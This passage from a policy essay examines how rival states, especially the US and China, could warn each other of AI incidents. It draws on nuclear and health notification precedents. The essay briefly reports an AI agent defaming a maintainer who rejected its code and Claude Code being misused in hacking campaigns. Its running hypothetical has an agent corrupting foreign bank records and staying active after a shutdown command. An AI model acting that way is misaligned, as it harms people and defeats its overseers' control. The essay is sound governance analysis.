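The sixth criterion matters most for the bank case. Suppose A's company insists it has the agent under control, and the damage so far is moderate. The incident still escalates if the agent is spreading through B's banks from a data centre in A, because stopping it requires action in A. B can establish most of this from its own logs.

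Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the scheme. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the five escalations was for a campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. One of the two alerts was for an agent that researched and publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

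The severity scale failed for psychological harm. Neither of the two incidents used to test it reached Level 4 in any category, and both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. One of them is an ongoing condition with no beginning or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Under the sixth criterion, such a condition would justify an international warning every day. Gomez and colleagues would rather react to an abnormal rise in such cases, as financial regulators do with fraud losses.

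Their treatment of military AI is inconsistent. The second criterion excludes no field, yet in the test they discarded the Israeli military's reported use of AI targeting systems as out of scope, although it would have been the most severe incident of the ten. Rivals can't leave this vague. If military systems are outside the arrangement, B cannot know on the night of the attack whether A's silence means nothing happened or the agent belonged to A's army.

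### Two instruments that states already use

Experts brought together by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. To rate an event, officials first ask whether it is relevant to radiation or nuclear safety. If it is, they assess its effects on people and the environment, its effects on the barriers and controls at the site, and the loss of "defence in depth", the layers of precautions that should prevent an accident. This last criterion allows them to rate near misses.

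They then rate the event from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident), or place it below the scale. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one before, according to the IAEA. When details are missing, a country can issue a provisional rating and later explain any difference from the final one.

Each country rates its own nuclear and radiological events. In Britain, for example, a national officer has the final say on the rating, according to *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale*, a guide from the nuclear regulator, ONR. The officer reports events at Level 2 or above to the IAEA.

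The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014) advises against using an INES rating to decide on an emergency response. Responders have to act early to protect people, and officials rate an event afterwards. The scale is for explaining events consistently to the public and covers only civilian uses. A country's legal duty to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident depends instead on whether the radiation could cross a border.

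Public health has an instrument for use while an event is still going on. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on the spread of disease, begins with a short list. A country must report any case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, its national contact office asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
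- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The country must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, even if nobody has confirmed the cause. If there are fewer, the WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* classes the event as "not notified at this stage", and the office reassesses it when it learns more.

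If A and B had a version of Annex 2 for AI, A would have to warn B as soon as it knew that one of its agents had corrupted bank records abroad. The incident is serious and unusual, so it meets two of the criteria, which is enough to require a warning. A could send the warning before finding out who had instructed the agent. With a version of INES, A would still be waiting for an audit of the damage, so Annex 2 is the better model for a trigger. INES would be useful afterwards, when both governments have to tell the public how bad the incident was.

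A weakness of Annex 2 is that a government can delay notification by assessing an event slowly, because Article 6 of the regulations, as the Council of the EU reproduces it, requires notification within 24 hours of the assessment. A WHO compilation of proposed amendments (2023) shows that Russia and Malaysia asked for a 48-hour limit on the assessment, and that India, the United States and New Zealand proposed much the same. The United States and Russia were on very bad terms at the time, but both wanted to limit how long an assessment could take.

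### How long a company may wait

A's government can't assess an incident until the company reports it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for other harms. The five-day limit covers stolen model weights and applies even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. Companies can leave information about near misses until one of their four-weekly updates or the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident ending.

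If A were an EU country, its company could obey the code and still report the attack long after B's banks had opened. It might even have the full five days, because the disruption is arguably not irreversible if B can restore its records from backups. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and California's allows 15 days for critical safety incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

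### What rivals would have to work out together

Triggers based on harm need the least shared science. Each country can count its own deaths and financial losses, so countries need only agree on the units and the amounts, which counts as coordination on the five-grade scale. But the existing scales do not match. China's guidelines for generative AI emergencies sort incidents into four levels of severity, the MIT scale has five, California uses numbers, and the EU relies on legal terms such as "serious". Someone would have to draw up a conversion table. Raters using the same scale may also apply it differently. When a language model and human coders rated the same incidents for the MIT repository, they disagreed about severity 20% of the time, a rate Gomez and colleagues consider unacceptable for deciding on a trigger.

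A list of incidents that countries must always report needs careful drafting and regular revision, but no measurement. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues that red lines set the thresholds and that monitoring real incidents provides the evidence for refining them. Rival states could do much of this using incidents that are already public.

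Capability triggers are the most demanding. A model's score depends on how testers phrase the task, which tools they allow and how hard they try to get its best performance, so two competent teams can place the same model on opposite sides of a red line. To avoid this, rivals would need at least a common test procedure, and they could find out whether it works only by testing the same model and comparing results. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with Chinese and British leads, mentions joint testing of frontier models through the international network of safety institutes. China is not a member of the network, so it can learn from those tests only what the members publish.

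Officials who classify events by judgement need a lot of shared practice, though they don't need a common measurement. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, studied how well the Annex 2 questions identify the events that countries should report. They concluded that more prescriptive criteria and training for the people applying them could improve the results. The officials who apply INES have a detailed manual and normally meet every two years to compare experience.

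American and Chinese officials could do something similar by separately classifying the attack on Hugging Face and then discussing where they differed. This would take little effort and expose no secrets. It would also be useful to do before the two governments settle the thresholds for their new incident channel.

### False alarms

Shared calibration means agreeing on how a measured signal translates into the quantity that matters. An example with illustrative figures shows why it is worth some effort. Suppose B examines 1,000 suspicious events in a year, of which 20 (2%) are real emergencies. Its test catches 18 of these (90%), but also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980 events (10%). An official who acted on all 116 alarms would be right only 18 times, or about 16% of the time.

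If B cuts its false-alarm rate from 10% to 2%, it gets about 20 false alarms instead of 98, and about 48% of its alarms are real. If it instead caught all 20 emergencies but kept the 10% false-alarm rate, only 17% of its alarms would be real. Emergencies are rare, so most of the benefit of a better test comes from recognising harmless events.

Suppose A sends B a warning based on A's own test. If that test has a 2% false-alarm rate, the warning has about an even chance of being right. If the rate is 10%, the chance is less than one in six. B should respond quite differently in the two cases, but can't tell them apart from the warning alone. The two governments could measure these rates by running both tests on a common set of past incidents and harmless staged ones, without showing each other their models.

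The two sides should probably share definitions but run separate tests. If each test has a 10% false-alarm rate and only events that set off both count as emergencies, about 10 false alarms and 16 real emergencies remain, so 62% of the alarms are real. They would miss the other four of the 20 emergencies. The gain also depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes. Two copies of one test would be wrong about the same events, so the second would add nothing.

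B can improve some of this alone by keeping better logs, practising on incidents inside its own borders and demanding stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. But demanding stronger evidence can make it miss real emergencies. If B cut its false-alarm rate to 2% but caught only 60% of emergencies, 38% of its alarms would be real and it would miss eight emergencies. To reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies, B has to learn which of its past alarms were real, and much of the evidence about incidents that began in A is in A.

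B would also be guessing that 2% of suspicious events are real emergencies. Public incident databases depend on voluntary submissions and news reports, so they cannot show how many suspicious events turn out to be harmless. If only 0.5% were real emergencies, even the better test, with its 2% false-alarm rate, would be right only 18% of the time when it raised an alarm.

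## Warning a rival of an accident: the nuclear record

Once two governments have agreed on triggers, one has to send the warning, and the other has to receive it and decide whether to believe it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on this problem for decades, starting with equipment.

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced the American and Soviet governments that their leaders needed a faster way to reach each other. Eight months later they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which set up the Moscow-Washington hotline as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone line. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

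Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each side supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet and a year's worth of spare parts. The Americans also sold the Soviet side encoding machines. These arrangements required compatible equipment, translators and telegraph standards that international bodies had already written, but no shared knowledge of nuclear weapons.

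The hotline had no triggers either, and American negotiators had thought it unnecessary to list in advance the situations in which leaders might use it. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes how Washington used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. The Soviet Union could see the ships but not why they were there.

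The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) specified which events required a warning. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Both duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

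A government needs little more than a map and a schedule to give notice of a launch. The other two duties are harder, because it has to judge how its rival would interpret an event and may have to admit that its own sensors are giving unclear readings. But neither duty requires joint measurements, since each side examines its own weapons and radar screens.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for almost three days, while the wind carried radioactive material over their territory. The 1971 agreement did not require Moscow to warn them, because it dealt with weapons and missiles and bound Moscow only towards Washington.

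Sweden found out about the Chernobyl accident by chance. On the morning of 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear power station set off the radiation monitors at the gate, and the national radiation authority heard about it at around 10 a.m., according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986). The managers could not find the source and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away.

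Other measurements soon showed that Forsmark was not the source. Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, report raised radiation levels all along Sweden's east coast and say that an early analysis by the country's defence research institute ruled out an atmospheric nuclear test. Finland had similar readings, and weather data showed that the material had come from the east.

The Swedish embassy in Moscow then told the Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. The Kyiv Post recounts that they denied it, and did not confirm it when approached again that afternoon. Persson, a Swedish expert whose analysis had prompted the calls, remembered fearing that he had made a mistake and caused a political crisis. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening.

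Within a day, Swedish scientists had worked out what kind of event it was and roughly where it had happened. They could not tell from measurements in Sweden whether the reactor was still burning or how much more material it would release. An honest warning on 26 April would also have given Sweden two days to prepare.

Soviet officials became much more open over the summer. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, went to Moscow in early May and flew over the site, becoming the first foreigner to inspect it. From 25 to 29 August, Soviet experts explained the accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna. They spoke freely about most of the defects in the reactor's design and operating procedures, although Fischer says they still tended to blame the operators more than the system. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem* called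 the initial silence an outrageous cover-up but found the technical report straightforward by Soviet standards.

Experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August to draft a treaty on how to warn one another. They agreed on it before the Vienna meeting opened, when the Soviet experts had not yet explained to them what went wrong.

### The Convention on Early Notification

The IAEA's member states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September 1986. It entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the Chernobyl explosion. Fischer calls this record speed for preparing and approving an agreement between governments. A companion treaty on assistance entered into force in February 1987.

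Article 1 defines the trigger as an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers nuclear reactors wherever they are, fuel and waste plants, transport, radioactive sources for medicine and industry, and nuclear power sources in spacecraft.

Under Article 2 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the country with the accident must notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, every country that is or may be physically affected. It must first report the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location, then promptly send more detailed data. Article 7 requires each country to have a contact point that is available at all times.

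Article 5 lists the data. It closely follows the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which came from a May 1984 meeting of experts and observers from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Guidelines, 1985 | Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|
| Which facility is involved | Which facility or activity is involved |
| Nature and time of the accident, and its possible development | The same, plus the assumed or established cause |
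| Characteristics of the release | The same, including quantity, composition and height where practicable |
| Weather and water conditions for forecasting its spread | The same, both current and forecast |
| Protective measures taken or recommended | Protective measures taken or planned |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Results relevant to the release across borders |
| How the emergency develops and ends | Updates at intervals, including the end |
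| No separate item | Predicted behaviour of the release over time |

A country only has to send the data it has at the time, so it can give a warning before it understands the accident and correct the details later.

Nuclear weapons were the most difficult subject. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the American expert came to the experts' final session with instructions to oppose, on national security grounds, even an implicit reference to weapons activities. He also argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard for detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

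On the last day, the experts settled on Article 3, under which countries "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily. France's expert preferred compulsory reporting of all nuclear accidents, but he also claimed an implicit right to withhold information that might endanger national security. Reporting remained compulsory for accidents at military reactors that met the conditions of Article 1.

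Rivals could copy this compromise for AI by making notification compulsory for commercial models and voluntary for military ones. They would probably reach an agreement sooner, but B would still not know how to interpret A's silence.

Several experts also complained about the trigger. Nobody had defined "radiological safety significance", and the Dutch expert pointed out that the country with the accident would decide both whether a release was significant and how likely it was to affect other countries. The Swiss expert had wanted a trigger that was easier to recognise, requiring a country to warn others if it took measures to protect its own population from radiation. An AI version might require A to warn B whenever A told its own banks to disconnect from an agent.

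### Why the treaty came so quickly

The earlier scientific work saved time. The IAEA's staff gave the experts drafts to start from, and much of the content was already in the guidelines. The need was also well known. In a 1982 IAEA questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries indicated that they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone, according to the US government's audit office (GAO, 1985).

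But the guidelines had not been enough. The American expert recalled that states had not been ready to adopt conventions until the few months before he spoke, despite his government's 1981 proposal and the IAEA's guidelines. The Soviet Union took part in the meeting that wrote the guidelines on notification, yet it kept silent about Chernobyl fifteen months after the IAEA published them. Most likely, Chernobyl created the political will to adopt conventions, and the guidelines let governments do so quickly.

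The experts also saved time by leaving some of the science for later. The 1985 guidelines had recommended that neighbouring countries compare their monitoring equipment and sampling techniques, and take part in exercises to check that their measurements agreed. The convention requires none of this. It also lacks an article that Argentina's expert called vital, which would have required affected countries to send their own contamination measurements to the IAEA for distribution. The chairman named standard terms and measurements as a high priority for future work.

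So the convention needed a shared list of useful data, but not calibration or an agreed scientific threshold. American and Chinese experts could draft a similar list for AI incidents now, even if neither government is ready to sign anything. If an accident then made both governments eager for an agreement, they could start from that list.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres to improve their exchange of warnings about military activities. The idea came from a working group started by U.S. senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, which had proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss nuclear doctrine. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) provides for a centre in each capital, connected by satellite links and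 matching fax machines. The two governments gave the centres a narrower job, mainly transmitting notifications that other agreements require, beginning with missile launches. The centres have no role in managing crises, and the hotline remains reserved for leaders.

The two sides agree in advance on the content and format of each type of notification. Both have to mean the same thing by the terms used in a notification about a missile, and the arms treaties define many of those terms. The centres therefore depend on far more joint technical work than the hotline did, although their staff do little of that work.

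*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how these centres work in practice. Their messages are in effect pre-authorised, so a senior official does not have to pick up the phone each time. Operators test the line every two hours. The centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty before Russia suspended it in 2023.

The importance of this routine became clear in 1995, when Norwegian scientists planned to launch a research rocket. They sent the Russian foreign ministry an accurate warning in good time, but it never reached the defence ministry or the people watching the radar. When Russia's early warning system detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have got through if the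 procedure had included the Russian centre, which is part of the defence ministry.

By contrast, on 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". No one had prepared a form for that message, but the agreement allows extra messages as a sign of goodwill, and the operators already had a working line.

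Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear war. They also expect China would need some persuading to set up its own, because its officials are not used to routine communications without constant supervision by their superiors.

### Reviewing each other's reactors

Countries exchanged messages about civilian reactors and also let foreign engineers examine the plants. The IAEA started its Operational Safety Review Team programme in 1982 and sent the first team to a power station in South Korea in 1983. Demand rose sharply after Chernobyl. A typical team had five or six experts from different countries and two or three IAEA staff, who spent about three weeks examining how a plant was run, including its maintenance and emergency plans. By the end of 1995, according to Fischer, such teams had visited 69 plants in 28 countries. Of the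 IAEA members with working power reactors, only Belgium, India and Kazakhstan had not received one.

The companies that run the plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Its members review one another's plants and keep the results confidential, which makes it easier to be frank about mistakes. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Under it, each country reports on the safety of its nuclear power stations, and the others question the report at a regular meeting. Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to reach that agreement, compared with five months for the convention on warnings.

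Peer review can prevent accidents, and if one happens, foreign engineers already know something about the plant. But the IAEA teams only give advice, and none of these reviews replaces a warning. The reviews also did not keep the warning system up to date. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* reports that ten days after the Fukushima accident in 2011, IAEA head Yukiya Amano asked for a reassessment of the international emergency framework because it dated from before the information revolution.

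### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In October 2017 most European countries detected airborne ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. No country had reported a release. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), a study led by Olivier Masson of France's nuclear safety institute, reports concentrations from a few tenths of a microbecquerel to more than 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Even the highest level was harmless, but such a widespread cloud implied a large release, which the study estimated at about 250 terabecquerels.

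World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports that the study drew on about 70 experts and more than 1,300 readings from 176 measuring stations in 29 countries. The stations had collected air over different periods, so their results were not directly comparable. If a filter runs for a week but the cloud is present for only one day, the weekly average is a seventh of that day's concentration. Masson's team therefore estimated how long the cloud had stayed at each station and corrected the readings.

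The team also compared ruthenium-106 with ruthenium-103. Ruthenium-103 decays faster, so the ratio between them indicates how long ago the fuel left its reactor. The study's supplement, *Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017*, gives these ratios and discusses whether the material could have come from a satellite re-entering the atmosphere, as Russian experts had suggested.

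The study concluded that the most likely source was Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals where the Russian state company Rosatom reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak had had an accident. When the study appeared in July 2019, Nuclear Engineering International noted that nobody had reported an incident there or at any other Russian nuclear facility. An earlier inquiry had found too little information to verify any of the suspected sources.

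The measurements make Mayak a much more plausible source than the alternatives, but they do not show what happened inside the plant. The 1986 convention is also vague about what triggers the duty to report. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it had no such duty because the release had no safety significance for other countries. The Convention on Nuclear Safety would not have helped either, because it covers power stations and Mayak is a reprocessing plant.

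### What a receiver cannot measure

In both 1986 and 2017, foreign scientists identified the radioactive material and its approximate origin without help from the country responsible. Such findings let a government decide whether to test food or keep people indoors. They also make a denial harder to believe, although they cannot force an admission. Under pressure from Sweden, Moscow admitted the 1986 accident within a day, but in 2017 it kept denying responsibility.

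In the bank case, B could fill in part of a list like the one in Article 5 from its own logs. It would need A to tell it what caused the incident and whether the operators could still stop the agent, and B would decide from those answers whether to treat the incident as an attack.

B would also have a harder job than the Swedes. Ruthenium-106 has the same properties in every laboratory, but an agent might conceal its activity by deleting logs or routing its traffic through other countries. If banks elsewhere had also been hit, their logs would help B trace the route, as readings from 29 countries helped trace the ruthenium.

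## Warning a rival of an AI incident: the US-China channel

B would need a working line to someone in A who knows what B cannot learn from its own logs. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up such a line for AI, a little over two years after their first official talks on the subject.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks towards politics and trade.

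In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, so the diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. This was an easy case of coordination because nobody had to define an AI system or check anything. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

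### The agreements of 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

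On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same round of talks also covered tariffs.

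Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and at its end each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
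| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). The Chinese text keeps the old name. This could cause confusion if someone forgets that SI is Washington's new term for AI, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A duty officer in Beijing who read "SI incident" in that sense would not count any incident so far as one.

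Neither text gives much more detail. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the notifications would contain. Two months later, EconoTimes still found nothing public about staffing, thresholds or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

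Bessent described American hopes more fully in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed neither subject.

### The Shenzhen meeting

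Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The article mentions neither the incident channel nor military AI.

The American account was different. The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, though both presidents affirmed the same principle that year. In a declaration issued in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin promised talks on nuclear risks but did not mention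 AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on AI safety, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention it, and the BigGo report is weak evidence that the agreement exists.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The leaders still met, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes an hour of talks and a brief hug at the airport. A chip dispute evidently doesn't have to stop the two presidents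 from meeting, but it could still delay work between their officials.

By 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange due that month, and in early December there was still no public report that experts had met. They may have met quietly, or one of the governments may count the talks in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two countries have publicly agreed to create an incident channel, but so far there is no public sign that it works.

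### Why the older lines failed

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* explains why neither would be adequate for AI. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, published this set of provisional recommendations after the Beijing summit.

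Calls on the hotline went unanswered during two crises. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near the island of Hainan.

The defence link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so in the bank case the call would come two days after the banks had opened. The link also went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several related military dialogues in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, and Elmgren and Koh think this made the link unusable in practice.

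The notice period is procedural, so the two governments could agree to shorten it if they wanted a faster line. The unanswered calls are a harder problem, because better equipment or a shared glossary would not have made anyone pick up in 2001. Elmgren and Koh add that the people on the existing lines lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and that the governments have no common definitions or procedures for one. Shared technical work could help with both.

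### A narrow channel

Elmgren and Koh propose a channel that only carries messages. Using it would be voluntary, and neither government would take on obligations the other could enforce. It would include only the United States and China, because they lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.

They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Gradual problems, such as a model becoming less accurate over time, don't count. The bank case would qualify. The attack on Hugging Face might not, because it probably didn't require a large-scale response. If the channel were used only for incidents that meet this definition, it could go unused for years.

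They therefore also want regular exchanges outside emergencies. They propose three tiers that determine when to use the channel and how it works in each case. Their preview does not define the tiers, but it draws on a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. An everyday tier for sharing information would give operators the kind of practice that staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers get from routine messages.

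Elmgren and Koh would place the channel in civilian agencies because they expect political shocks to disrupt military institutions more easily. For the US, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the US nuclear centre, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They hope the regulator could pass a notification to technical staff without first sending it up the political hierarchy. That may be optimistic, given the close supervision of Chinese officials that Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe.

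So far, the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier have handled the talks, alongside trade. This gives the talks access to senior officials, but it also makes it easier for either government to use the channel as leverage over tariffs or chips. Elmgren and Koh recognise that Washington will worry about China demanding concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally. They cite China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as a sign that this is starting to happen.

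The most debatable part of the proposal is that it excludes attribution, meaning any finding about who was responsible. The channel would cover accidents, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state actors, while the governments would handle clear attacks by a state through other channels. The obvious advantage is that an engineer in one country could report what an AI agent is doing without first getting permission to discuss whether their own government is guilty.

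But on the night of the bank attack, B can't yet know whether the incident belongs in the channel. The exclusion works only if B can use the channel before deciding that, and if A answers technical questions even when the answers might implicate its own government. The two governments should probably agree that anyone may use the channel while the cause is unknown, and that asking about an agent does not count as an accusation.

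### A standing dialogue

The institute's other design is broader. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled on the 1998 US-China agreement on military encounters at sea. The two countries would use the dialogue to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards.

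A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, including some from the military, whom Elmgren and Koh's channel would keep at a distance. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Including military specialists could help B interpret A's silence about military systems, but it would also expose more of the dialogue to the kind of retaliation that disabled the defence link.

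The reviews are the most valuable addition because they could give B the evidence it needs from A to learn which of its past alarms were real. Unlike a phone line, which only carries the alarm, a review meeting gives people a reason to come back three months later and explain what happened. The two sides could hold one without sharing a model.

The two designs are fairly compatible. The governments could open the narrow channel first and, while officials use it, work out better definitions through the dialogue. If they waited for the definitions, they might have no channel when the next serious incident happened.

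### What a usable notification would contain

Elmgren and Koh recommend a standard template and name existing work that could feed into it, including the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents and the public AI Incident Database. Article 5 of the nuclear convention is another good starting point. Adapted to the bank case, a notification might look like this:

| Field | What A might write | Can B interpret it without shared definitions or tests? |
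|---|---|---|
| Time and contact | The company noticed the activity at 02:40; call this officer | Yes |
| Source of the activity | Network addresses and accounts the agent is using | Yes, and B can block them |
| What the agent has done | It altered records at three banks | Yes, by comparing its own logs |
| The model | Name, version and developer | Yes if the model is public; otherwise the name means little |
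| Its instructions | The company told it to test the company's own software | Yes, though B cannot check this |
| Control | "Loss of control" | No, unless both sides define the term |
| Abilities | It scores highly on tests of hacking skill | No, unless both sides know the test |
| Severity | "Level 4" | No, unless both use the same scale |
| Confidence | "Probably an accident" | No, unless B knows how often such judgements are wrong |
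| Measures taken and requested | A has shut down one cluster and asks B to disconnect two banks | Yes |
| What A doesn't know, and the next update | Copies may exist elsewhere; next message at 05:00 | Yes |

B could understand seven of the eleven fields without earlier joint work, except for the name of an unreleased model. These are also the most urgent fields, because B would learn from them what to block, which banks to disconnect and whom to call. A template and a reliable translation would be enough to communicate them.

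A can make two of the other fields clearer by describing what it has observed. It can write that engineers sent a shutdown command at 03:10 and the agent was still active at 03:30, rather than "loss of control", and give the number of accounts affected rather than "Level 4". A good template would start with observations like these and leave labels for later.

The agent's abilities and A's confidence are harder to put in plain terms. B may need to know whether the agent could break into banks it hasn't yet reached, because disconnecting every bank in the country would do great damage. A can say its model is good at hacking, but B can't tell how good without knowing the test. "Probably an accident" could mean that A's engineers have read the agent's full record or that they are guessing. For these two fields, the rivals need common tests or experience of how reliable each other's judgements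 are.

None of this tells B whether A is honest. A false message could fill in every field perfectly.

### What the sender knows

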